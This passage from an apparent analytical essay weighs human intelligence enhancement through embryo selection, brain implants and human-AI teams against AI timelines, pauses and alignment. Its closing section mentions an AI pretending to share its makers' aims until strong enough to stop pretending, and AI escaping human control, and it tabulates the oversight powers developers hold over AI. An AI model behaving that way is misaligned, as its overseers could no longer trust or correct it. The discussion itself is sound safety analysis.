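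Future scores will be better, but estimates differ on how much. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen calculated that common variants could explain at least a third of the variation in IQ, which would cap the gain from ten embryos at about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper bound at about 6 points. The lower figure is safer to use, because Branwen's estimate comes from comparing unrelated people and may include family effects that don't help to tell siblings apart.

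Companies already sell embryo scores for complex traits, but a promised gain in IQ means little unless the company also states the number of embryos and the score's correlation with IQ among siblings. With the 12 per cent score, a company could truthfully advertise a gain of 9 points to couples with 100 embryos, while a couple with five would gain about 4. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that fertility clinics do not offer this screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready.

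The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents with ten embryos and a genetic score that explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The child from the top-scoring embryo would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below 100. They also tested genetic scores for height in 28 large families with grown children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the top score was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five.

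Older mothers produce fewer embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Parents who also select against heart disease or depression will get a smaller gain in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought much larger changes would require a second technology.

### Many generations in a dish

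That technology is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, and it would allow iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. It would then combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to produce a new batch, and repeat the process. Only an embryo from the final round would become a child. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits the current form of the idea to Shulman in 2009.

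Each round of selection would compress a human generation into months. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos each round would add up to 65 IQ points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten, with smaller gains per round as the embryos become more alike.

Scientists have made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not yet in humans. Much of the difficulty is in reproducing the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire special patterns of these marks as they form in the body, and an embryo with the wrong marks will not develop properly. Benson-Tilsen calls this problem the main bottleneck for all strong genetic methods.

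Benson-Tilsen considers the rest of the problem much easier. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. If researchers could trigger it in cells that keep growing in culture, they could select among the cells repeatedly without making an embryo each time. He estimates that this could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. Assuming a correlation of one third between score and IQ, he calculates that a ten-standard-deviation increase in score would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

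That conversion relies on the 12 per cent score keeping most of its accuracy within families. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, scores from 2022 explain 4.9 per cent of the variance in IQ. At that accuracy, r would be 0.22 and the same selection would add 33 points.

Editing embryos could raise intelligence more directly than selecting among them. In *Embryo editing*, Branwen considers the strongest variants from a 2015 study, each of which adds about half an IQ point. One successful edit would have matched the entire gain possible from selection with the genetic scores available then, and a laboratory could make more than one edit. A gain of 100 points would take about 200 edits of that size, and more in practice because most known variants have smaller effects.

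Selection can rely on variants that are merely inherited along with the DNA that affects IQ, but editing has to change that DNA itself. The variants identified in genetic studies are often just near the causal ones, so a laboratory that didn't know the causes could make 200 flawless edits and change IQ very little.

No one can yet make that many edits reliably, either. The first known births from edited embryos, in 2018, followed an attempt to change a single gene. Researchers have begun to model larger numbers of edits. A 2025 paper by Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, which is on the If Anyone Builds It reading list, considers how editing many variants at once could affect disease, but not intelligence.

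### Does the arithmetic hold beyond the human range?

All these forecasts use an additive model, in which each variant raises or lowers intelligence by a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the genome. The model works reasonably well for ordinary differences between people. The largest forecasts assume it still works for a genome with hundreds more favourable variants than anyone has ever had.

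There are almost no data to test this assumption. A study of 300,000 people would include about ten who are at least four standard deviations above average and probably none at five or more. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations corresponds to an IQ of 205, which no test can measure, because an IQ score is based on a person's rank among other people.

Animal breeding offers some evidence that the additive model of genetic effects still works far outside a trait's original range. Breeders have pushed many traits that far, and modern meat chickens weigh about four times as much as 1950s chickens of the same age. But many of these chickens have weak legs and failing hearts, which nobody had selected for.

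The chickens' troubles illustrate pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits. Carmi Lab notes that variants linked to higher IQ tend to go with a higher risk of autism and anorexia. If a disorder affected 2 per cent of people, and each standard deviation gained in IQ raised the underlying liability to it by a tenth of a standard deviation, using the 4.3 per cent score to choose the best of ten embryos would raise the risk to about 2.1 per cent. A gain of seven standard deviations would raise it to about 9 per cent. A side effect too small for any study of embryo selection to detect could therefore become serious in a heavily edited child.

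The risk of side effects from replacing unfavourable genetic variants depends on why those variants exist. Some may be mildly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, and replacing those should have no downside. Others may have survived because they do something useful elsewhere in the body. A laboratory could screen against known side effects and accept a smaller gain in IQ, but it can't screen against those that nobody has noticed.

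Current scores use only common variants, so an embryo with an excellent score may still carry a rare mutation that does serious damage. Repeated selection also lowers the score's accuracy, r, because each round of genetic shuffling separates some of the score's markers from the nearby DNA that affects IQ. Researchers could prevent this by retraining the score on people with similar genomes, but none of them would have grown up yet.

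Smaller gains don't require this leap, because the additive model only has to hold among genomes like those of living people. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, about one person in 30,000 already has a genome with an expected IQ of 142 or more. Of a million children with such genomes, nearly 50,000 would reach an IQ of 160 through ordinary variation in upbringing and luck, compared with about 30 in a million people today. One round of embryo selection could not produce such children, because even a perfectly accurate genetic score and a thousand embryos would add only 24 points.

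## Do people and AI together beat AI alone, and for how long?

People can work with AI without surgery or a new generation of children, and many already do. But observers can easily mistake the software's ability for the person's. Anyone who copies a chess program's moves can beat a grandmaster without adding anything to the program's play.

A team therefore counts as a separate route only if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy. They use "human augmentation" for a team that outperforms the person, whether or not it also outperforms the AI. If the AI would do better without the person, the capability comes from AI in the ordinary way.

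### When overruling the AI helps

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. A person checks the answers and may overrule any of them. The person repairs 3 of the errors but also spoils 6 answers that were right, so the team scores 87 and the AI alone would have scored 90. In general,

gain over the AI alone = e × r − (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, r is the share of those errors that the person fixes, and s is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person spoils. The gain is positive only if r/s is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than 9 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI errs 2 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than 49 times as likely.

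The person in the example is only 4.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With the same habits, they would gain about four correct answers per hundred when checking an AI that gets 30 wrong, but lose about six when checking one that gets 2 wrong. Even a perfect checker could gain only 2 in the second case. So a person who checks equally well throughout can go from helping to harming as the AI improves.

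The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If one of the last two errors would kill a patient, catching it may be worth introducing several harmless errors. The ceiling also applies only to a fixed list of questions, so it doesn't limit a scientist who thinks of a better question.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version that covers both partners. A team that never changes an answer on which the person and the AI agree beats both of them exactly when its choices in disagreements are right more often than not, both when it sides with the person and when it sides with the AI.

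They checked this against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the results per 100 diagnoses. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of who was right and wrong.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors repaired | Correct AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 13.1 | 16.1 |
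| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73 | 83 | 78 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78 | 81 | 80 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| Growths in the colon | 77 | 73 | 80 | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 19.1 | 8.7 |

In the first four rows, the AI alone did better than the clinicians alone, and the team did worse than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". In the last three rows, the clinicians alone did slightly better than the AI, and the team beat both. But five of the seven AIs were simulated, so the experimenters decided which cases the AI would get wrong. Real software may make mistakes that are easier or harder for a doctor to spot. The two real systems, for colon growths and spinal X-rays, were both in teams that beat the AI and the clinicians alone.

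### Experiments before and after language models

A much larger body of evidence shows the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They extracted 370 effect sizes, measured in standard deviations as in the drug studies. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone.

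The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review used the same set-up for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people were 81 per cent accurate and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more than the AI about a subject are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

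The type of work mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among set options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

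These experiments provide little evidence about a good division of labour. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person received the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, as Licklider proposed in 1960. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the software only sorted things into categories and that the experiments came before today's leading language models.

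People using a language model can still do worse than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, only slightly above the 74 per cent for those who had just their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

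*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tests rules that decide, question by question, whether to use a person's answer or an AI's. On one set of 717 questions, people working alone were right 46.1 per cent of the time and the better AI 53.4 per cent. The best rule only matched the AI's 53.4 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have scored 70.4 per cent, so people were right on some questions that the AI got wrong, but none of the rules could reliably identify those questions.

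Other recent results are more encouraging. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing a standard algorithm's recommendation, and some also saw a language model's advice. Across three scenarios, people with the model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for whichever did better, the model alone or people without it. This gain of about 10 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

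Checking published social science is a harder test, because it takes hours of work with data and code. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that researchers who took the lead and used AI as an assistant did better than those who let AI lead, but no better than those who worked without it.

A person may not need to make the final decision. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), synergy is well documented when the person and the AI answer separately and a formula combines their answers. This works only if they make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that they do in at least one field, the prediction of experimental results, where people and language models each have useful information the other lacks. The 2025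 paper also argues that most experiments give people too little chance to learn when the AI is likely to be wrong. If so, short trials understate what an experienced user can add, though a user who has learned one model's weaknesses has to start again when the next model comes out.

### How long people stayed useful in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with software that can beat them. After IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer. Freestyle chess allowed any combination of people and machines. Ozymandias (2019), in a forum history of freestyle chess, counts eight major tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes.

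An amateur who was expert in chess software beat grandmasters who had been expected to dominate, according to doc.surf's *advanced chess*. This suggests that skill at running the programs, by deciding which to trust and which positions to examine further, mattered more than great skill at chess.

Whether the teams were better than the best programs alone depends on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a strong 2013 program, Stockfish 4, to judge about 850 performances by freestyle teams and as many by computers from the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Agreeing with Stockfish more often doesn't necessarily mean playing better, so the second result should temper the first.

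Nobody has established when people stopped adding anything to the play of chess programs. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which is about a 2018 database, dates the end of real competition between the best human and a program to about 2005. But it still credits people with a role in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and research their openings with a program. Top correspondence games now nearly always end in a draw, so a small human contribution is almost impossible to detect in the results.

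After chess programs overtook people, a human partner therefore stayed useful for perhaps three years in fast games and possibly more than ten in slow ones. The programs improved steadily over that time, while the rules and aim stayed the same. A language model's skills change with every release, so its human partner has less time to learn them. But research has no fixed aim, and a person can contribute by choosing one.

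### Trials with programmers

Programming is closer than chess to the work that could make people transformatively capable, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has studied it repeatedly. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a Language Log post that reprints the study's abstract, reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent.

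Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools. With AI, 10 of the original programmers took 18 per cent less time on tasks and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect (METR, 2026). The programmers had also become reluctant to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger.

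*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial time saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative.

Estimates without a control group are much higher. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records from January 2026 of seven staff members working with the programming agent Claude Code. Another AI guessed how long each task would have taken without help, which implied speedups of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a loose upper limit, partly because people use an agent most where it helps most. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that researchers must be more than twice as productive, though some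 colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as before. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which programmers with AI wrote far more code but did not release correspondingly more software.

METR's most recent trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

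All these figures measure augmentation, comparing people who have AI with people who have none or a weaker one. The 1.8-fold speed-up would be the same even if Fable 5 could have done the whole job overnight by itself.

### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed a partnership in which the person would remain essential. Dupuis and janus argued that building AI agents to do alignment research by themselves would be dangerous, because researchers would be handing the pursuit of goals to AI without knowing how to make that safe. In their proposal, a person would supply the purpose and keep the work coherent over weeks, and a language model trained only to predict text would supply variety and unexpected ideas.

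Their main example was Loom, a program that janus used for writing. The model produces several continuations of a passage, and the user picks one, edits it and asks for several more. This creates a branching tree of drafts, and the user's skill lies in steering through it. The evidence for the proposal was mainly janus's own account of working this way. The proposal also acknowledged that the method might speed up AI research in general, including dangerous research.

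Enthusiasts still use Loom and similar tools, but AI companies trained their models to be assistants and then agents, which need much less steering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Cyborgism treated the person's constant attention as a safety feature, but companies have to pay for that attention.

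### What people still add in late 2026

The companies' own reports show that people are still involved in their research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. It also found that people still took part in the components that AI was beginning to automate. But people can take part in a job without improving the result, so their involvement does not show how much they add.

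A better guide is how much AI agents can do alone. In OpenAI's tests, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A competent engineer still adds a great deal to that kind of programming. On tasks that agents already complete, the engineer can at most improve the result or speed it up, and the override arithmetic begins to apply.

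Ordinary office work still needs people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

Teams of researchers and AI may already be making much faster progress than researchers used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic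 also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google found no significant acceleration, which is another reason not to rely on the figure of two.

Human-AI teams probably beat AI alone on long, loosely defined research, because AI alone still fails at much of it. That makes teaming with AI a real route to human enhancement today, unlike brain implants or gene editing. On short tasks with checkable answers, adding a person often no longer helps. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, and if OpenAI meets its 2028 target, people's contribution to AI research could shrink within a year or two.

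OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. They may keep doing this after it stops improving the research, because a company can reserve decisions for its staff even if they aren't the best judges. Once the AI is the better judge, people in that role are there to keep control and don't make the team more capable.

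## Could human enhancement matter before AI does?

Human-AI teams are already at work, but brain implants and genetics have not yet produced any greatly enhanced people. If AI alone becomes transformative first, enhanced people will arrive too late to help align it, and most of the capability that needs aligning will be in AI systems.

### Comparing the dates

Some of the earliest predicted dates for advanced AI come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately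 slows AI down by much.

The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which they take to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Simple extrapolations of several trends give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But much of this evidence comes from one company, so the forecast could easily be a few years too early.

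The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May. Respondents forecast when most of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Both dates assume that the panel will reach this agreement this century, and the median probability of that was 80 per cent in each group.

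The panel's milestone is harder to reach than building an AI researcher, but that explains only part of the gap. The panel also answered before METR's report. Its median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical. The earlier dates deserve more weight, but they are too uncertain to justify ignoring the later ones.

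A reasonable estimate is that strong genetic methods will take 15 to 30 years to come into wide use, because scientists still can't make human eggs and sperm from stem cells and clinical trials are slow. The first children then need at least 20 years to grow up. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay by Benson-Tilsen, estimates that $200 million to $1 billion could make the technology work in 5 to 10 years. Another guesses that useful results are about 50 years away, but says they haven't looked into it closely.

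Nobody has a well-founded date for enhancement through BCIs. Bashkansky makes the most hopeful forecast, that by 2035 devices will make people think faster even with the AI switched off. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major improvement would need more than a hundred times as many connections as current implants have. If each tenfold increase took five years, the hardware would not be ready until 2036 at the earliest, and any long trials in healthy people would come after that.

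The table shows how many years AI would have to wait for each route if it would otherwise arrive in 2027 or in 2050.

| Route | Enhanced adults from | Delay if AI is due in 2027 | Delay if AI is due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI teams | now | none | none |
| BCIs, most hopeful forecast | 2035 | 8 years | none |
| Genetics, ready in 5 to 10 years | 2051–2056 | 24–29 years | 1–6 years |
| Genetics, ready in 15 to 30 years | 2061–2076 | 34–49 years | 11–26 years |

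Even a child conceived today through ordinary embryo selection, with a gain of a few IQ points, would not turn 20 until 2047.

Genetic enhancement could still matter if the panel's forecast is right, though it looks hopeless if the 2027 forecast is. The median expert's answers imply a 40 per cent chance of no AGI by 2065, combining a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive this century with a one in four chance that, if it does, it arrives after 2065. Some people therefore think the work is worth starting now. If AI had a steady 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of its arriving between 2066 and 2076. In those cases, speeding up the work so that enhanced adults arrive in 2066 instead of 2076 would put them ahead of AI.

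### What could hold AI back?

AI progress might stall for technical reasons. Today's models learned many of their skills from human writing and demonstrations, so they might improve much more slowly once there is little left to copy. But a stall has become harder to believe in now that AI is making breakthroughs in mathematics, as Shantanu Jain of OpenAI points out in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by staff of AI companies. A stall would also have to last for decades to give genetic enhancement time to matter first, even though thousands of researchers would be trying to end it.

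Human enhancement could matter first if advanced AI were banned. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide halt to advanced AI first and human enhancement second. According to the institute's January 2024 strategy update, quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, they thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should leave the problem to smarter successors.

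Some people want human enhancement to come before alignment because they expect only one chance to get alignment right. They think a first superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone, so researchers could not learn from the failure. Enhancement would also give the world a way to use the time gained by halting AI development. Otherwise, a treaty might hold for thirty years and then collapse, with alignment still unsolved and computers more powerful.

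If Anyone Builds It adds two ways smarter people could help even if they never solved alignment. They might design better treaties and institutions, or advance medicine and technology so fast that there would be less reason to rush to build superhuman AI.

The plan's main weakness is the length of the halt. With AI due in 2027, governments would have to hold it back for 24 to 49 years, through many elections and changes of leader. Unless the halt also covered computers and algorithms, they would keep improving and make a secret project cheaper every year. The plan could still be right if alignment is as hard as the institute believes, but it would depend on a political achievement at least as unusual as the scientific one.

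Carlsmith treats enhancement as a fallback. His preferred plan, in a later essay of the series, is to build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and use it to align stronger AI. He thinks this could be impossible in principle, either because people aren't clever enough to build such an AI safely or because research at the level of top experts isn't enough to align stronger AI. People could then give up on superintelligence, or seek what he calls "enhanced human labor", work of much higher quality than anyone can do now.

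Human enhancement is attractive because enhanced people might keep human values by default, so nobody would have to work out how to put those values into a machine. Carlsmith supports cautious work on this path but thinks it unwise to rely on it. Biological methods would take a long time to develop, and the enhanced brains would still work at biological speed.

Carlsmith gives special attention to whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a person's brain into software closely enough to reproduce their thinking and motives. An emulated scientist could think much faster than a living one, and a laboratory could make thousands of copies. If the copying changed the person's motives too much, Carlsmith would count the result as AI.

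Brain emulation would make aligning people much more like aligning software in practice. Developers could pause an emulated person, restore an earlier version or edit the code, so most technical alignment research would apply immediately. Doing any of this to a human mind would raise ethical questions that are much less pressing for today's AI.

### Slowing down by agreement

A milder possibility is that countries agree to develop AI more slowly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", meaning that each side could check the other's compliance.

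Ten years would be long enough for the most hopeful BCI forecast but much too short for genetic enhancement. If the genetic technology were ready in 5 to 10 years, the oldest enhanced children would be four to nine years old in 2040. A slowdown also might not preserve much work for human-AI teams. In the scenario as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

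Support for being able to slow AI development extends to the top of the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which soon had 1,171 signatories. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

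The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The statement calls for the option to slow AI later, but not for a slowdown now. It does not specify how long a slowdown should last or mention human enhancement. Tools built to delay AI by a year for security work might also help enforce a thirty-year halt, but most of the signatories have not said they would want one.

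### Is the window too narrow?

Even a long halt to AI development might not let human enhancement come first. To improve an adult brain greatly, neuroscientists might need to know how it learns, plans and stores ideas. Programmers could then write the same methods into software and run them on faster hardware. If neuroscientists could instead record and control neurons in enough detail to improve the brain, they would be close to emulating all of it. Enhancement would come first only if people learned enough to improve a brain but not enough to copy or imitate it.

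This is a serious objection to hopes for BCIs that write complex ideas into the brain. It is much weaker against genetic enhancement, because embryo selection can use polygenic scores, which link DNA to test results, without anyone understanding how the brain produces those results. Chicken breeders similarly got heavier birds without understanding how muscle grows.

A ban on using the knowledge to build AI could also keep the window open. Its drafters would have to decide whether an emulated person counts as AI. Counting emulations as AI would rule out the fastest form of enhancement, which the institute's own strategy update gave as an example, but exempting them would let a company run millions of emulations on the grounds that they are people.

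### Would smarter people speed up dangerous AI?

Many very able people already build AI, and there is little reason to expect enhanced people to avoid the field. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in November 2025, replies with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence should help.

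He adds that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than cutting one open. Smarter researchers should also more easily see that they were building something lethal. And companies would find it harder to justify that risk if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases.

The reversal test is weaker than it looks, because the risk depends on which kinds of work speed up most. Benson-Tilsen argues this himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He distinguishes research that relies on huge training runs, which inspectors can detect from the chips and electricity they use, from theoretical research that a few people can do on ordinary computers. Intelligence probably helps theoretical research more, and such research is much harder to regulate.

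Enhancement that helps everyone could still favour dangerous AI research. In an invented example, hard thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time in theoretical AI research but 30 per cent in negotiating a treaty, where much of the rest goes on persuading people and waiting for them to decide. If enhanced people did the thinking three times as fast, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 2.5 times for the research and 1.25 times for the treaty. Alignment research also needs hard thinking, but Benson-Tilsen notes that it is harder to divide among many people and offers fewer useful experiments.

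More than a thousand researchers and executives signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI could escape human control, but their companies went on developing it. This is evidence that recognizing the danger is not enough to make companies stop. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, explained in a comment that no one is willing to stop alone. Unless governments changed these incentives, enhanced researchers would face them too.

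So Benson-Tilsen's reply is convincing only under a ban that also deals with small theoretical projects, or if enhancement improves people's judgement as well as their problem-solving. Without a ban, genetic enhancement will probably arrive too late to speed up AI much. AI companies, however, already use human-AI teams to build better AI.

### Could AI speed up enhancement?

AI could also bring enhancement forward. It might find a way to give laboratory-grown eggs the right epigenetic marks, or design gene editors that make fewer mistakes. If AI made this research ten times as fast, 15 to 30 years of work would take 18 months to three years. The children would still need 20 years to grow up, so the first enhanced adults would appear around 2048 or 2049. With AI due in 2027, even then it would have to be delayed by more than 20 years for enhancement to matter first.

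Methods for adults have more to gain, since they don't require a new generation to grow up. But each trial still takes months or years, because researchers have to wait to see whether a treatment has made someone better at new problems or only at the test. Carlsmith suggests using a narrow "scientist AI" to help develop brain emulation or another form of enhancement. An AI that could make biology research ten times faster might be transformative, so this approach works only if its makers can keep the AI limited or have already aligned it.

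### Conditions for each route

Human-AI teams are a viable form of human enhancement now, and will remain one as long as adding a person improves the AI's work. That could still be true after a superhuman AI researcher arrives. Lifland and colleagues define such a researcher by comparing AI alone with people alone, so a team might outperform both. AI that outperformed top experts at virtually everything would probably end the benefit of adding a person in most research. Such AI could arrive before 2028 or not until the 2050s.

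Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) could matter before AI does if transformative AI takes until at least the mid-2030s and implants improve the thinking of healthy people. On the most hopeful forecast, this would require delaying AI by eight years from 2027, but the delay needed could be several decades. Existing drugs and scalp stimulation are too weak to matter however long AI takes. Editing the genes of adult brains would matter only with a long delay and evidence that it works.

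For genetic enhancement to matter before AI does, AI that is otherwise due in 2027 would have to be delayed by 24 to 49 years, or by a little over 20 if AI speeds up the biology. If AI is due in 2050, the delay would have to be between 1 and 26 years. A stall or a ban could last that long. A ten-year slowdown like the one in *AI 2040* would be too short if AI is due in 2027, but long enough if AI is due in 2050 and the technology is ready in 5 to 10 years. Emulation could matter first only if a ban on AI still allowed emulation, or if something else delayed AI for a long time.

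## Is an enhanced person easier to align than an AI?

If AI stalls or governments hold it back, greatly enhanced people could appear first, and everyone else would have to live with their aims. A modestly enhanced person would probably start with more acceptable aims than an AI built from scratch. But if those aims turned out to be bad, nobody could correct them the way developers correct software.

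### What developers can do to an AI but not to a person

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks the difficulty of correcting people outweighs any head start they have over AIs. Kaarel Hänni, who disagrees, quotes him in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* as saying that enhancement has "a deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment".

Millidge points out that people want status, pleasure and power for themselves, and that some can plan a coup for years while appearing loyal. He also thinks wealth and power tend to make people worse. Researchers worry that an AI might pretend to share its makers' aims until it was strong enough to stop pretending, and people are already known to be capable of this.

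He then lists what developers can do to an AI. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for a person.

| Power | Over an AI | Over a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mind | Record every internal number without disturbing the AI | Make partial recordings, which the person notices |
| Copy | Run any number of exact copies | Nothing close, since even clones develop differently |
| Pause and roll back | Stop at any moment and restart from a saved version | Nothing close |
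| Control experience | Choose the training data and build simulated worlds | Provide schooling, alongside friends, books and curiosity |
| Retrain or edit | Adjust the network until its behaviour changes | Offer teaching, therapy or drugs, which an adult can refuse |
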